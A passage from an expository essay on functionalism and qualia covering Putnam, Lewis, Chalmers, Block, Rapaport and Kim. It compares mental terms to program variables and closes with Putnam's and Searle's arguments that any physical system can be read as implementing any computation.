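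Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, allowed the transitions to have probabilities and applied the model to whole organisms. He proposed, as an empirical hypothesis rather than an analysis of the word "pain", that a creature can feel pain if it has the right kind of machine table and none of its parts has such a table. He added the condition about parts so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain. Under this hypothesis, the creature is in pain when its sensory inputs fall within a certain class. Putnam could describe the right kind of table only roughly. It would have to let the creature prefer some things to others and learn from experience. The painful inputs would come from sensors that signal damage, and they would rank very low in the creature's preferences.

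Most functionalists have since replaced machine tables with Ramsey sentences because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state in a machine table is the total state of the system. A machine is in only one such state at a time, but a person can have a headache, want lunch and believe that it is Tuesday all at once.

### The argument from multiple realizability

Putnam's main argument against the identity theory was about other animals. If pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain, then that state must occur in every mammal, reptile and octopus that is in pain, and in any extraterrestrial that is, and it must be impossible in any creature that can't feel pain. Putnam admitted that such a state might exist. Octopuses and mammals have evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells, so evolution might also have produced the same basis for pain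 more than once. But identity theorists say that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, so their theory is false if even one kind, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one does.

An identity theorist could define a single physical state as "the human state or the octopus state", but Putnam dismissed this as a trick. He also thought we have better evidence that different species share a role than that they share the physical state that fills it. We call an animal thirsty because it looks for water and stops once it has drunk enough. We can infer something from this behaviour about how the animal's internal states are organised, but much less about their chemistry.

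If octopuses feel pain but have no C-fibres, the argument refutes the claim that pain is C-fibre activity in every creature, but not the same claim about human beings alone. Jaegwon Kim, the best-known critic of the argument, took this narrower position. He argued that if human and Martian thought have quite different physical bases, they obey different laws and belong to different sciences, and "thought" is only a superficial label for both, as "jade" is for two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite. Block is willing to accept this view of thought but not of experience. If a human being and a Martian both feel pain, they share more than a label, and a science of consciousness should explain what they share.

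### Mad pain and Martian pain

Lewis had suggested how one word could apply to different fillers. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) he described a madman whose pain feels just like ours but has strange causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis also described a Martian with a hydraulic mind, whose pain has the usual causes and effects but a different physical basis. When someone pinches the Martian's skin, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid.

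Lewis thought that both cases were possible and that a simple theory could allow for only one. Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that a functionalist who equates being in pain with having a state that plays the pain role must deny that the madman is in pain. An identity theorist who equates pain with C-fibre activity must deny that the Martian is in pain.

Lewis's solution was to make "pain" relative to a population. A creature is in pain if it is in the state that usually plays the pain role in the appropriate population. C-fibre activity plays that role in most human beings, so the madman is in pain when his C-fibres fire, whatever they make him do. The inflated cavities play it in most Martians, so the Martian is in pain too. Lewis thought the appropriate population should, if possible, include us, since "pain" is our word. It should also include the creature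 in question, not be one in which that creature is exceptional, and be a natural kind such as a species. These requirements can conflict. He had no answer for a creature that is mad, alien and the only one of its kind, and did not think he needed one.

Lewis's theory oddly implies that how a state feels depends partly on the population of the person in it. Most people think that whether something hurts depends only on the person it hurts. Lewis held that we can't decide whether a state is pain without considering how it feels, just as we can't decide whether a number is composite without considering its factors. So if the population helps to determine whether a state is pain, it also helps to determine how the state feels. Suppose that the madman's wiring gradually became normal for human beings. C-fibre activity would no longer play the pain role in his population, so his pain would stop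 hurting, though nothing in his own body had changed. Lewis could include earlier generations in the population, but the madman's feelings would then depend on people who died long ago.

### A quale as something that plays the part of a number

William Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, tries to find a place for both roles and fillers. He starts from three claims that all seem plausible but can't all be true:

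1. The mental is functional.
2. Qualia are mental.
3. Qualia are not functional.

To support the third claim, he says that two people who agree about the colour of every traffic light could apparently have different colour experiences.

Rapaport's solution uses an analogy with numbers. The standard axioms of arithmetic, due to Giuseppe Peano, describe the natural numbers only as a sequence with a first member, in which each member has a successor. Many things form such a sequence. In 1965 Paul Benacerraf imagined two children, Ernie and Johnny, who learn to identify numbers with sets in different ways. With ∅ for the empty set, both of them take 1 to be {∅}, but they disagree about 3:

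- For Ernie, 3 = {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}.
- For Johnny, 3 = {{{∅}}}.

Ernie's 3 is a set with three members, including the number 1, while Johnny's 3 is a set with one member, which is not the number 1. The two sets can't both be the number 3, and arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Rapaport thinks each set can play the role of 3, as Richard Burton played Hamlet.

Rapaport then distinguishes the role a quale plays in a person's mental life from the physical state that fills it. The role is mental and functional, but the filler is not functional. Anyone who insists that the filler is mental must give up the first claim, while anyone who denies this must restrict the second claim to roles. He considers the choice arbitrary.

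He also gives a version using functions. Two functions can follow the same rule for getting from each value to the next, f(n + 1) = g(f(n)), and still differ because they have different values of f(0). If the rule is to add 2, starting from 0 gives the even numbers and starting from 1 gives the odd numbers. The rule corresponds to the role, and the starting value to the quale that fills it. A rule with no starting value corresponds to a creature with the role but no experience.

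This removes the contradiction and gives the felt quality a place in the account, but it does not explain that quality, and Rapaport admits that it does not solve the hard problem. The analogy with numbers is also weakest for felt qualities, which are what it most needs to cover. A mathematician can do arithmetic without knowing whether Ernie or Johnny is right, because arithmetic needs only the role, but somebody who wonders how red looks to another person already knows the role and wants to know something else. Rapaport is content that nobody can say which objects the numbers are, but he is not content to leave qualia in the same position.

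### Replacing neurons one at a time

Rapaport's proposal allows experience to vary with the filler while the role stays the same. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that this does not happen in the actual world. He defends the principle that any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs. In a brain, the components might be single neurons.

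His fading qualia argument begins by supposing that the principle is false.

1. Suppose that a robot has a person's exact functional organisation, with silicon chips in place of neurons, and has no experience.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into such a robot by replacing neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The functional organisation would stay the same throughout.
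3. Somewhere in the series experience would disappear, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, the replacement of one neuron would wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. No known fundamental law of nature has such a jump in it.
5. If it disappeared gradually, there would be someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe would see pale pink where the original person saw bright red uniforms. He would still say and judge that he saw bright red, because his functional organisation would be the same.
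6. It is very implausible that a conscious and rational being with nothing wrong with its thinking could be so mistaken about its own experience.
7. So the robot probably has experiences after all.

The philosopher John Searle instead imagined that during the replacement the patient would realise he was going blind and try to cry out, but would hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not have this horrified thought. The patient's remaining neurons are doing just what they did when they supported ordinary thoughts about basketball, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are having the new thought. Chalmers also considers real patients who are blind but insist that they can see. He does not count them as counterexamples, because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

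The fading argument does not rule out a robot that sees blue where the person sees red, since such a robot need not be wrong about how vivid or varied its experiences are. The dancing qualia argument is meant to rule out this possibility.

1. Suppose that a person sees red and a silicon duplicate of the same organisation sees blue.
2. Consider the series of replacements between them, in steps of a tenth of the brain. Ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from red to blue, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference to experience.
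3. Take the person at the start of that step and install the next tenth in silicon as a backup circuit, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control.
4. Each flip of the switch would change the person's experience, for instance from red to blue and back.
5. The functional organisation would not change, so the person would not notice, even while paying full attention to the colour.
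6. It is extremely implausible that experience could change so much without the person being able to notice.
7. So the duplicate probably sees red.

Chalmers admits some small loopholes, such as possible differences between shades too similar to tell apart, or between unattended experiences at the edge of vision. He adds that if experience depended on physical details beneath the functional organisation, the colours we experience might be shifting all the time, because the molecules in our neurons constantly change.

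Both arguments depend on their sixth premise, that a rational being could not be so badly wrong about its own experience. The evidence for this premise comes from people with ordinary brains. Someone who already distrusts the robot's reports of its experiences may also distrust Joe's, since Joe's functional organisation would make him say the same things whatever he felt. Chalmers says there is no point in carrying out the switching experiment because he knows he would report no change, though he thinks such a report would be hard to dispute. But people who believe his experience would change expect the same report, so it could not show that they are wrong.

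Even if the arguments succeed, they do not show that "pain" names a role. Chalmers claims only that, given the laws of nature, the same organisation always comes with the same experience. As he points out, this is compatible with both property dualism and physicalism. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle would also be true if only neurons and similar cells could have the organisation that consciousness requires.

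### A brain made of people

In his best-known objection to functionalism, Block tries to describe something that has the role without the experience. He first imagines a body that looks human on the outside. Its head contains a bank of lights connected to the sensory nerves, a set of buttons connected to the motor nerves, and a crowd of little men. A card on the wall shows the current state of the machine table. One man's only task is to press button O191 and change the card to "M" when the card shows "G" and light I17 comes on. Other men handle the other entries in the table, which describes a real person, so together they make the body behave as that person would.

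Block then replaces the little men with the population of China. Each citizen has a two-way radio and does the work of one little man, and together they control an artificial body. If a mental state is a role, then the whole system has a mind while the citizens follow their instructions, and it is in pain whenever the real person would be. Block doubts that the system has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything. He calls a theory liberal if it attributes minds to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them. He accepts the functionalists' complaint that the identity theory is chauvinist, but argues that functionalism is liberal and can avoid this only by becoming chauvinist.

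Putnam's rule about parts would exclude the nation, since each citizen can feel pain. Block thinks the rule is arbitrary. He imagines tiny intelligent creatures who build and operate things that behave exactly like our elementary particles. If someone ate food made of these imitation particles until they had replaced all the matter in her body, she would presumably still have a mind, but the rule implies that she wouldn't.

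Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to see how a hundred billion neurons could produce experience, and yet they do. He also extends the fading argument to the nation by imagining people with radios replacing a person's neurons one by one. The reply weakens Block's example considerably. We know that brains produce experience because we have them, not because it seems likely when we think about neurons, so a nation's seeming unlikely to produce experience is not strong evidence that it doesn't. But we have no such knowledge about nations, so the reply gives no reason to think that Block's system feels anything.

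### The harder problem

Block later gave a more moderate example, Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. He supposes that Data is like us in every functional respect that common sense recognises. Pain makes Data moan, for instance, and he judges which colours are closer to each other as we do. But his internal mechanisms differ from ours in some fundamental way, and nobody has found a physical property that he shares with us and that might explain a shared experience. Block's argument has four steps:

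1. We have no reason to think that such a creature is impossible.
2. Its similarity to us is a reason to think it conscious, but one that further discoveries could cancel.
3. The physical difference on its own does not justify the belief that it isn't conscious.
4. We have no idea what evidence would justify a belief either way.

Block calls this the harder problem of consciousness. Scientists have to base any theory of consciousness on creatures they already know are conscious, which means humans and animals with similar brains. They can't include Data without first deciding whether he is conscious.

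Block argues that Data's behaviour need not have the same kind of cause as ours. He compares two computers that do the same calculations, one by electricity and the other by moving fluid through pipes. The fluid causes the second machine's outputs, but we shouldn't conclude from this that the first machine also contains fluid.

Block insists that the harder problem leaves open whether Data feels anything. It is a problem for people who think that consciousness is real, probably physical, and not by definition a role. A functionalist who accepts Lewis's definition of pain can answer at once that Data is in pain, and Block acknowledges that some readers may take this as a reason to prefer such a view. The example is also consistent with Chalmers's principle, which applies to systems that match neuron by neuron or at a similarly fine grain, because Data matches us only in the ways that people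 know about through common sense.

### Whether the filler has to be alive

Some scientists and philosophers suspect that consciousness requires a biological filler. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness may depend on processes by which living things keep themselves alive, and that brains have no sharp division between software and hardware. Block argued that year that most theories of consciousness neglect the possibility that it may need biological mechanisms below the level of computation, such as the electrochemical workings of neurons. He observed that emphasizing roles makes AI systems look like better candidates for consciousness, while emphasizing biological fillers favours simple animals.

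A biological view can mean two things. The first is that only living tissue can play the role that consciousness requires. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), which Seth co-wrote, takes roughly this view of theories that tie consciousness to a material, treating them as limits on what could realise a given organisation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how changing the material might change the role. Carbon-based creatures breathe out carbon dioxide, a gas, but a silicon copy of a human being would breathe out silicon dioxide, which is sand. This first kind of biological view is compatible with everything Chalmers says, because the silicon system would not have the same organisation.

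The more radical view is that something could play exactly the same role and still feel nothing because of what it is made of. Campero and colleagues think appealing to carbon's intrinsic nature fits panpsychism better than biology, and that biologists are more likely to say carbon is simply a better building material. The radical view is the one that conflicts with Chalmers's principle, and there is little direct evidence for or against it. Every creature that scientists confidently regard as conscious has both the biological material and the organisation, so observing those creatures can't show which of the two matters.

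### Whether a role causes anything

People who take "pain" to name the role also have a problem about causation, which Kim pressed in the exclusion argument. Suppose someone touches a hot stove and pulls her hand away.

1. The movement has a sufficient physical cause, the firing of certain neurons.
2. Having some state or other that plays the pain role is not the same thing as having those neurons fire, since a Martian could have such a state without any neurons.
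3. The movement does not have two separate sufficient causes, as a death might if two assassins fired at once.
4. So having a state that plays the pain role did not cause the movement.

If pain is the role, then pain never makes anybody do anything. This is especially awkward for functionalists, who explain what pain is by what it causes. Lewis avoids the problem by identifying the woman's pain with the firing of her neurons, which does move her hand. But then her pain and a Martian's pain are different states that have only their role in common.

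Functionalists can question the third premise. The philosopher Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but the fact that it was red seems to explain the pecking better, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Red and scarlet do not compete as causes, since being scarlet is one way of being red. Likewise, having certain neurons fire is one way of having a state that plays the pain role, and any other state that played that role would also have moved the hand.

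This answer works well for effects that belong to the role, but less well for other effects of pain. Block imagines psychologists discovering that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch. This effect is not part of the common-sense understanding of pain, and a different state filling the same role might not have it, so the common-sense role would not explain it. Block sees no good reason why pain should explain a cry of "ouch" in one way and a change in pitch in another. A functionalist could add the change in pitch to the definition of the role, but then a Martian whose inflated foot cavities had no effect on his hearing would not be in pain.

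## What a program variable is, and where the comparison holds and fails

Programmers routinely refer to something by its role without knowing what fills that role. In the code of a computer game, "health" means whatever keeps track of how much damage a player can still take, and the programmer need not know which part of the memory chip does so. The word "pain" is like a variable name in several respects, but a word like "red" is more like the name of a value.

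### The parts of a variable

The game comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *The “hard” problem of consciousness is the least interesting problem of consciousness*. It has a variable called "health" with the value 12, and a rule that the player dies when health is zero or less. The name, which programmers call an identifier, appears in the source code, the text that the programmer writes. The type, here a whole number, determines which values the variable can have and what the program can do with them. The location is a place in the computer's memory, which is like a long row of numbered boxes, and the value is what the box currently holds. The program also needs code that uses the variable. One line puts 12 in the box, another subtracts from it when a monster bites the player, and another checks whether the number is zero or less.

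Physically, the value is a pattern of bits in memory. Each bit can be in one of two states, which in most computers are a tiny capacitor being charged or uncharged. Eight bits are enough to store a small number such as 12, which is 00001100. The same pattern can mean different things depending on its type. For example, 01000001 is 65 if the program treats it as a number, but a capital A if the program treats it as a letter.

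People use the word "variable" for more than one of these parts. The University of Alaska Fairbanks course notes *Identifiers, Values, and Variables* (2026) define a variable as an identifier that can be associated with a value, and add that the value need not vary. Harper's *Assignable References* (2016) uses "assignable" for the thing whose contents a program can get or set. Anyone who compares mental words with variables has to say whether the brain state is meant to correspond to the box or to its contents.

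Before the computer runs the game, a program called a compiler usually translates the source code into instructions for the processor. These instructions refer to a numbered box and no longer contain the name "health". Some languages, including Python, keep the names and look them up while the program runs. In either case, a programmer could normally change "health" to "zebra" throughout the code and players would still die at the same moments, because the deaths depend on the value and the code that reads it, not on the name.

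In an enumerated type, even the choice of value hardly matters. A programmer can list the four suits in a pack of cards as CLUBS, DIAMONDS, HEARTS and SPADES and leave the compiler to assign a number to each. The compiler might use 0, 1, 2 and 3, but 1, 2, 4 and 8 would work just as well, because the program uses the numbers only to tell the suits apart. The LessWrong post applies this to colours. Its imaginary program has a rule that seeing ORANGE leads to feeling happy, and the computer might replace ORANGE with 15 or with 2837. ORANGE gets its meaning in the program from the wavelengths that lead to it and from what the rest of the code does next, not from the number.

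The post's author finds this a helpful way to think about colour experience, but does not think it dissolves the hard problem. The author still has the impression of an extra "redness" apart from all the connections, and can't relate it to anything else worth caring about.

### The variables of logic

Lewis's method for defining mental words also used variables, but of a different kind. In "n times n is at least zero", the letter n is free, and the sentence is neither true nor false until someone specifies what n is. As nLab's *variable* explains, applying a quantifier, which is a phrase such as "for every" or "there is", turns a free variable into a bound one. "For every whole number n, n times n is at least zero" is true without anyone giving n a value. Programmers use "bound" in almost the opposite sense. In the notes from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, a bound variable is one that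 has a value.

A program can contain the instruction x := x + 1, which adds one to the number in box x. As an equation about numbers, x = x + 1 is false for every x. A program variable has a history, with one value before the instruction and another after it, whereas a logical variable has none because it only marks a place in a sentence.

The x in Lewis's Ramsey sentence is a logical variable, so it does not name C-fibre activity, just as the n above does not name seven. On his theory, only the word "pain" names C-fibre activity. Calling mental words "variables" in Lewis's theory therefore does not imply that the brain has storage locations like a computer's. The comparison with program variables is a separate idea and needs its own defence.

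### From a wavelength to the word "red"

The colour program in *Hard-problem agent* (Tomasik, 2014) is short enough to follow in full. It picks a random whole number from 380 to 749 and treats it as a wavelength of light in nanometres. It then uses the following correspondences.

| Wavelength | Stored code | Word | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620–750 | 00 | red | firetrucks |
| 495–570 | 01 | green | grass |
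| 450–494 | 10 | blue | ocean |
| 380–449 | 11 | purple | plums |
| 571–619 | (empty) | invisible | radio waves |

Suppose that the number is 662, as it is in the sample run on Reducing Suffering.

1. The program compares 662 with the ranges in the table and stores the code 00 in a variable called currentNeuralPattern.
2. It looks up the word for 00 and stores "red" in another variable, currentColor.
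3. It prints "I see red", taking the word from currentColor.
4. It goes back to the code 00, looks up the association, and prints "It reminds me of firetrucks."

The last row of the table is presumably an oversight. Yellow and orange light falls between the program's red and its green, so in about 13% of runs the program prints "I see invisible" and links the light to radio waves. The program contains no concept of colour from which someone could work out what it should do with a wavelength of 590. In an annotated *Hard-problem agent*, Tomasik and Muehlhauser describe the code only as a stand-in for a pattern of neural firing that people can't interpret.

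No variable in the program is named "red". The word occurs only in text the program can print and in comments, which are notes for human readers that Python ignores. The identifier currentNeuralPattern can't be the counterpart of the experience of red, because it is just a label in the source code. The variable itself can't be the counterpart either, because the program also uses it for green. The variable corresponds to something more general, such as whichever colour a person is seeing now. The experience of red would have to correspond to the variable holding the value 00.

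An identity theorist could say that this is all the experience of red amounts to in such a program. Lewis's method gives the same result in a more principled way. Suppose we define the experience of red as the state that is caused by long wavelengths and causes both the word "red" and the thought of firetrucks. When the variable currentColor holds "red", it fits part of this description, since long wavelengths lead to it and it leads to the printed word. But it doesn't affect the association with firetrucks, which the program looks up from the stored code, 00. So only the stored 00 fits the whole description.

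Tomasik himself prefers another answer. He writes on the website Reducing Suffering that "colors are as colors do", and he identifies a colour perception with the whole set of operations a system uses to process the colour. He calls locating the experience in the code itself an extreme version of the identity theory, partly because swapping two arbitrary codes would then be enough to change the experience.

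The two answers differ on when the experience happens. After the program has printed its line about firetrucks, 00 stays in memory until the run ends, even if nothing reads it. If the experience is the stored code, it also lasts until the run ends, but if it is the processing, it lasts only while the program is using the colour, and it has no exact location in memory. Similarly, we can ask whether a pattern in a person's visual cortex could be an experience of red if nothing elsewhere in the brain responded to it. The comparison with programs makes this question clearer but can't settle it, because a programmer can describe the program either way.

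### The comparison stated exactly

In a careful version of the comparison, "the experience of red" names the state that does in a person's brain what the stored 00 does in the program. The other parts correspond as follows, where N1 is the firing pattern Lewis's method would pick out.

| In the program | In a person |
|---|---|
| The variable currentNeuralPattern | Whatever part of the visual system changes with the colour the person sees |
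| Its holding 00 | The firing pattern N1 |
| The code that reads it | The processes that lead from N1 to speech, memory and belief |
| The stored text "red" | The word "red", as the speaker's brain stores it |
| Identifiers and comments | Labels that a neuroscientist might use |

"Red" and "pain" are poor examples of variable names. A variable can hold any value of its type, and a program may change that value from 00 to 10, but people use "the experience of red" for the same kind of experience each time. The phrase is more like RED in an enumerated type, a fixed name for one of several values. The intensity of an ache is a better example of a variable, because a number that rises and falls could represent it.

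The enumerated type also fits Lewis's view that "pain" names different states in humans and Martians. Suppose two compilers translate the same source code for two kinds of computer, and the first represents RED as 0 while the second represents it as 3. RED then names a different pattern of charges in each computer.

### Where it holds

The strongest similarity is that one state can have two descriptions. A game designer says that the player's health is zero, and an engineer says that eight particular capacitors have no charge. Both are describing the same state, but their sentences have different meanings. No sentence about charges could translate "health is zero" for every computer that runs the game, since another machine might use a different part of its memory or a different kind of memory. This example serves Place and Smart at least as well as lightning or a packing case.

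Programmers can also express Smart's distinction between identity and correlation clearly. Two names can refer to the same box. If "health" and "h" do, and the program stores 9 using "h", then reading "health" also gives 9. The programmer could instead have created two boxes and written code that always updates them together. Someone who saw only the values could not tell these arrangements apart, but a program can. Harper explains that it can compare two references, which are values that give access to an assignable, to check whether they lead to the same assignable.

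Nobody can run a check like that on a pain and a brain process, so Smart had to argue from simplicity that they are identical. The example makes the identity theory easier to understand but gives no new evidence for it.

People can also use both variables and mental words competently without knowing anything about the hardware. Rapaport gives an example from a programming language for a simulated robot called Karel. Karel has a basic instruction for turning left but none for turning right, so a programmer defines "turnright" as three left turns. Seven left turns would have the same result. Other programmers can use "turnright" without knowing which definition is in force, and they do not have to rewrite anything if someone changes it. People could use "ache" without knowing about the brain in the same way if it too picks something out by what it does. Lewis's critics dispute that "ache" works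 this way.

### Whether software states cause anything

If the comparison is right, a mental state can be a cause only if a program state such as "health is zero" can be one. Kim's exclusion argument is a reason to doubt that it can, because the charges in the memory chip and the rest of the circuitry are enough to produce everything that appears on the screen.

Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley addressed this question in *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003). A virtual machine here is a machine that exists because some software is running. A chess program, for example, has bishops, legal moves and threats to the queen. A description of the computer purely in terms of physics would not mention these, but Sloman and Chrisley held that they are real and that events in a virtual machine cause other events, including physical ones. A threat to the queen leads the program to examine certain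 moves, and the move it selects changes the pixels on a screen.

There is a good case for taking this literally. Suppose a player's health has just reached zero and the player dies. If one of the capacitors had held slightly more charge but still counted as empty, the player would have died anyway. If the health had been 1, the player would have survived. The value being zero made the difference, not the exact amount of charge. As with the colours in Yablo's pigeon example, the value and the charges do not compete as causes, because the charges make up the value.

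Unlike a machine described by one of Putnam's tables, a running program can have many states at once, and some of them may have no immediate effect on its output. A chess program, for example, might keep examining moves with the screen off. Similarly, someone could have a pain that led to worries and plans but never to a groan, and a functionalist could describe the pain's role mostly in terms of other mental states.

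All this assumes that the capacitors really hold a number. Some philosophers dispute that and think the number is just a convenient way for people to talk about the capacitors. If the assumption is correct, software states show that a state can be wholly physical and still cause things under a description that physics does not use. That removes an obstacle to functionalism. It gives no reason to think that any software state is felt, because the argument about the game is the same whether or not there is something it is like to have a health of zero.

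### Where it strains

In a program, somebody chose the variable names and decided what the values would stand for, whereas nobody decided what the firing of neurons would stand for. Tomasik, for example, decided that 00 would go with long wavelengths and with the word "red".

The names can also mislead. In 1976 McDermott warned AI researchers about what he called "wishful mnemonics", and Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* gives UNDERSTAND, GOAL and BELIEVE as examples. A programmer who gives part of a program one of these names may come to think the program understands or believes something, though the name is no evidence that it does. Tomasik's variable name currentNeuralPattern is also a wishful mnemonic, since his program has no neurons. If he had called the variable "x7", the program would print the same sentences, but fewer readers would be tempted to see a mind in it.

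This difference weakens the analogy more than it weakens the theory behind it. Lewis defines a mental state by the causes and effects it already has, and evolution and learning can produce these without a programmer. So a physicalist can reject the idea that the brain contains labelled boxes and still hold that a state's place in a network of causes makes it the experience of red.

Another difference is who does the naming. The programmer who writes "health" is outside the game, whereas a person who says "I see red" is using a word that their own brain stores and produces. The word therefore corresponds to the text that Tomasik's program prints, and the brain state leads to it much as the program's lookup leads from 00 to "red". This is an ordinary causal process, which suits a physicalist, but it does not by itself settle what the word is about. In the program, "red" goes with light of 620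 to 750 nanometres just as reliably as it goes with 00, and in ordinary English "red" mainly describes objects such as tomatoes. To treat the word as a name for the inner state, a physicalist has to appeal to something more, such as the difference in how people use "that is red" and "that looks red to me".

The codes also leave out how colours resemble one another. Orange looks more like red than blue does, but in an enumerated type ORANGE and BLUE are both just different from RED. (Some languages order the values, but only by their position in the programmer's list.) A programmer who cared about resemblance would instead store three numbers for each colour, giving the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen. Red is then (255, 0, 0), a common orange is (255, 165, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 255), so we can calculate that orange is nearer to red than blue is. Unlike the codes, these numbers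 are not arbitrary, because most ways of reassigning them among the colours would destroy the resemblances.

The same issue came up in the comments on avturchin's May 2026 LessWrong post, *Qualia are internal variables but they are taken from different realm*. One commenter argued that the brain has no compact slot for colour and represents red as a rich pattern that carries associations such as warmth. The reply was that this describes the functional role of red, and that red itself, as one colour of the rainbow, needs only about three bits, enough to distinguish eight things. Three bits may be enough to name a colour, but they don't explain why orange looks closer to red than to blue. If resemblance is part of how red looks, as it seems to be, the commenter has the stronger argument.

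The difference that critics of physicalism care about most is that hardly anyone asks how a variable feels. Once a programmer has described the box, the value and the code, no further question about "health" seems to need an answer, whereas with pain one does seem to remain. Tomasik (2014) is a partial exception. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, he gives a very small but nonzero ethical weight to present-day programs that learn from rewards, because their learning has parallels with reward and punishment in animal brains, not because they contain variables.

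A physicalist can reply that we are puzzled by pain and not by "health" because we are the system that has the pain, and we have no access to the code. Gary Drescher attempts to explain the puzzlement this way by comparing qualia with gensyms, symbols that a Lisp program can tell apart but cannot otherwise examine. The reply may be correct, but it goes well beyond the comparison with variables. Arguing that nothing about pain remains to be explained because pain is like a variable assumes the conclusion, since pain appears to raise a further question that a variable does not.

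### The same comparison without physicalism

In a post, avturchin accepts that qualia are internal variables but draws a non-physicalist conclusion. In the equation E = mc², the letter E stands for energy but is not itself energy. Physicists needed a symbol and borrowed one from the Latin alphabet, which has its own history. Avturchin suggests that the brain is in a similar position. It can't use a wavelength of light as its own sign for red things, so it needs a symbol from somewhere else, and the feeling of red is that symbol. On this view, qualia come from "a different realm" and the mind uses them. Avturchin tentatively adds that they are a special kind of mathematical object that depends only on itself and therefore can't be explained. Avturchin says explicitly that the hard problem remains.

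A physicalist will object that the symbols a computer works with are all physical. The letters in "health" come from the alphabet, but they belong to the source code, and the compiler can discard them, leaving only a pattern of charge. So if qualia are like letters in an equation, they seem to do nothing in the brain, much as identifiers do nothing in a compiled program. In the comments, avturchin argues against this by pointing to instructions such as x := x + 1, where a variable that never appears in the input or output still has causal power. But that power belongs to the value stored in the computer's memory, which is physical.

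However, a programmer would normally say that the box contains the number 12. A number is not made of atoms, and the same number can be in a million computers at once. In this sense the value of a variable is an abstract object, and only its representation in memory is physical. Someone drawn to the idea that qualia are mathematical objects can compare them to the number, while a physicalist would compare them to the charges in memory. The charges explain what the computer does next, which favours the physicalist view of computers. Extending this view to experience requires the further premise that whatever plays the role of red in the brain is physical, and the comparison with variables does not establish that.

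## What makes a physical state the state of a computation

Computational functionalists think that people see red or feel pain because of the computations their brains carry out. Whether somebody is in pain doesn't depend on how anyone else describes their neurons. So for them, implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation it really carries out, has to be a fact about the brain and not about the person describing it. In a computer game, by contrast, it hardly matters whether a memory chip really holds the number 12 or the number is only a convenient way to talk about the chip's charges.

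### The mapping account and Putnam's theorem

The simplest theory of implementation requires only a function f that pairs a system's physical states with a program's states so that, as *Computation in Context* (2024) explains, the physical changes mirror the program's steps. If f pairs physical state p1 with program state m1, and the program goes from m1 to m2, then the system must go from p1 to a physical state that f pairs with m2. In the game, f pairs the bits 00001100 with 12 and the bits 00001011 with 11. When a monster's bite takes the player's health from 12 to 11, the charges in the chip change from the first pattern of bits to the second.

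This theory doesn't limit the choice of f. Putnam, whose machine tables had started computational functionalism, used this freedom in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, where he offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, such as a rock. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

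To see how the proof works, suppose that a stray voltage on a wire takes three values, one second apart. One simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. Another starts in state C, moves to D and stays there.

| Time | Voltage on the wire | Switching machine | Stopping machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 2.1 V | A | C |
| One second later | 3.4 V | B | D |
| Two seconds later | 4.0 V | A | D |

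The wire implements the switching machine if we let f pair 2.1 and 4.0 volts with A, and 3.4 volts with B. It implements the stopping machine if we instead pair 2.1 volts with C and the other two voltages with D. Both pairings satisfy the mapping account for these two seconds. If A were the state of seeing red and B the state of seeing green, the wire would see red, then green, then red again.

The recipe works for any program. We list the physical states in the order they occur, write the program's states next to them, and call this pairing f. It could fail only if the same physical state occurred twice when the program needed two different states. Putnam ruled this out with the principle that an ordinary system is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks keep changing it. In his example, he divided the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven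 one-minute stages and assigned them alternately to states A and B.

If running the right program is enough for having a mind, then a rock has every mind that a finite-state automaton could have. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism could not be the foundation for a theory of the mind.

He claimed less about machines with inputs and outputs, because f can't pair those arbitrarily. A rock, for example, can't implement a machine that accepts nickels. But he argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those same inputs and outputs, whatever happens inside the system. Functionalism would then be no different from behaviourism, which it was supposed to replace.

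### Searle on syntax

Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar, as Shagrir recounts in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. Searle's general thesis was that syntax, meaning symbols and the rules for manipulating them, is not intrinsic to physics. An object has its mass and charge whether or not anybody is interested in it, but on his view a voltage is a symbol only because somebody treats it as one.

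*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) illustrates this with an example from Spencer and colleagues, a logic gate that turns two input voltages into one output voltage.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V |

If five volts means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes AND. If zero volts means "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR.

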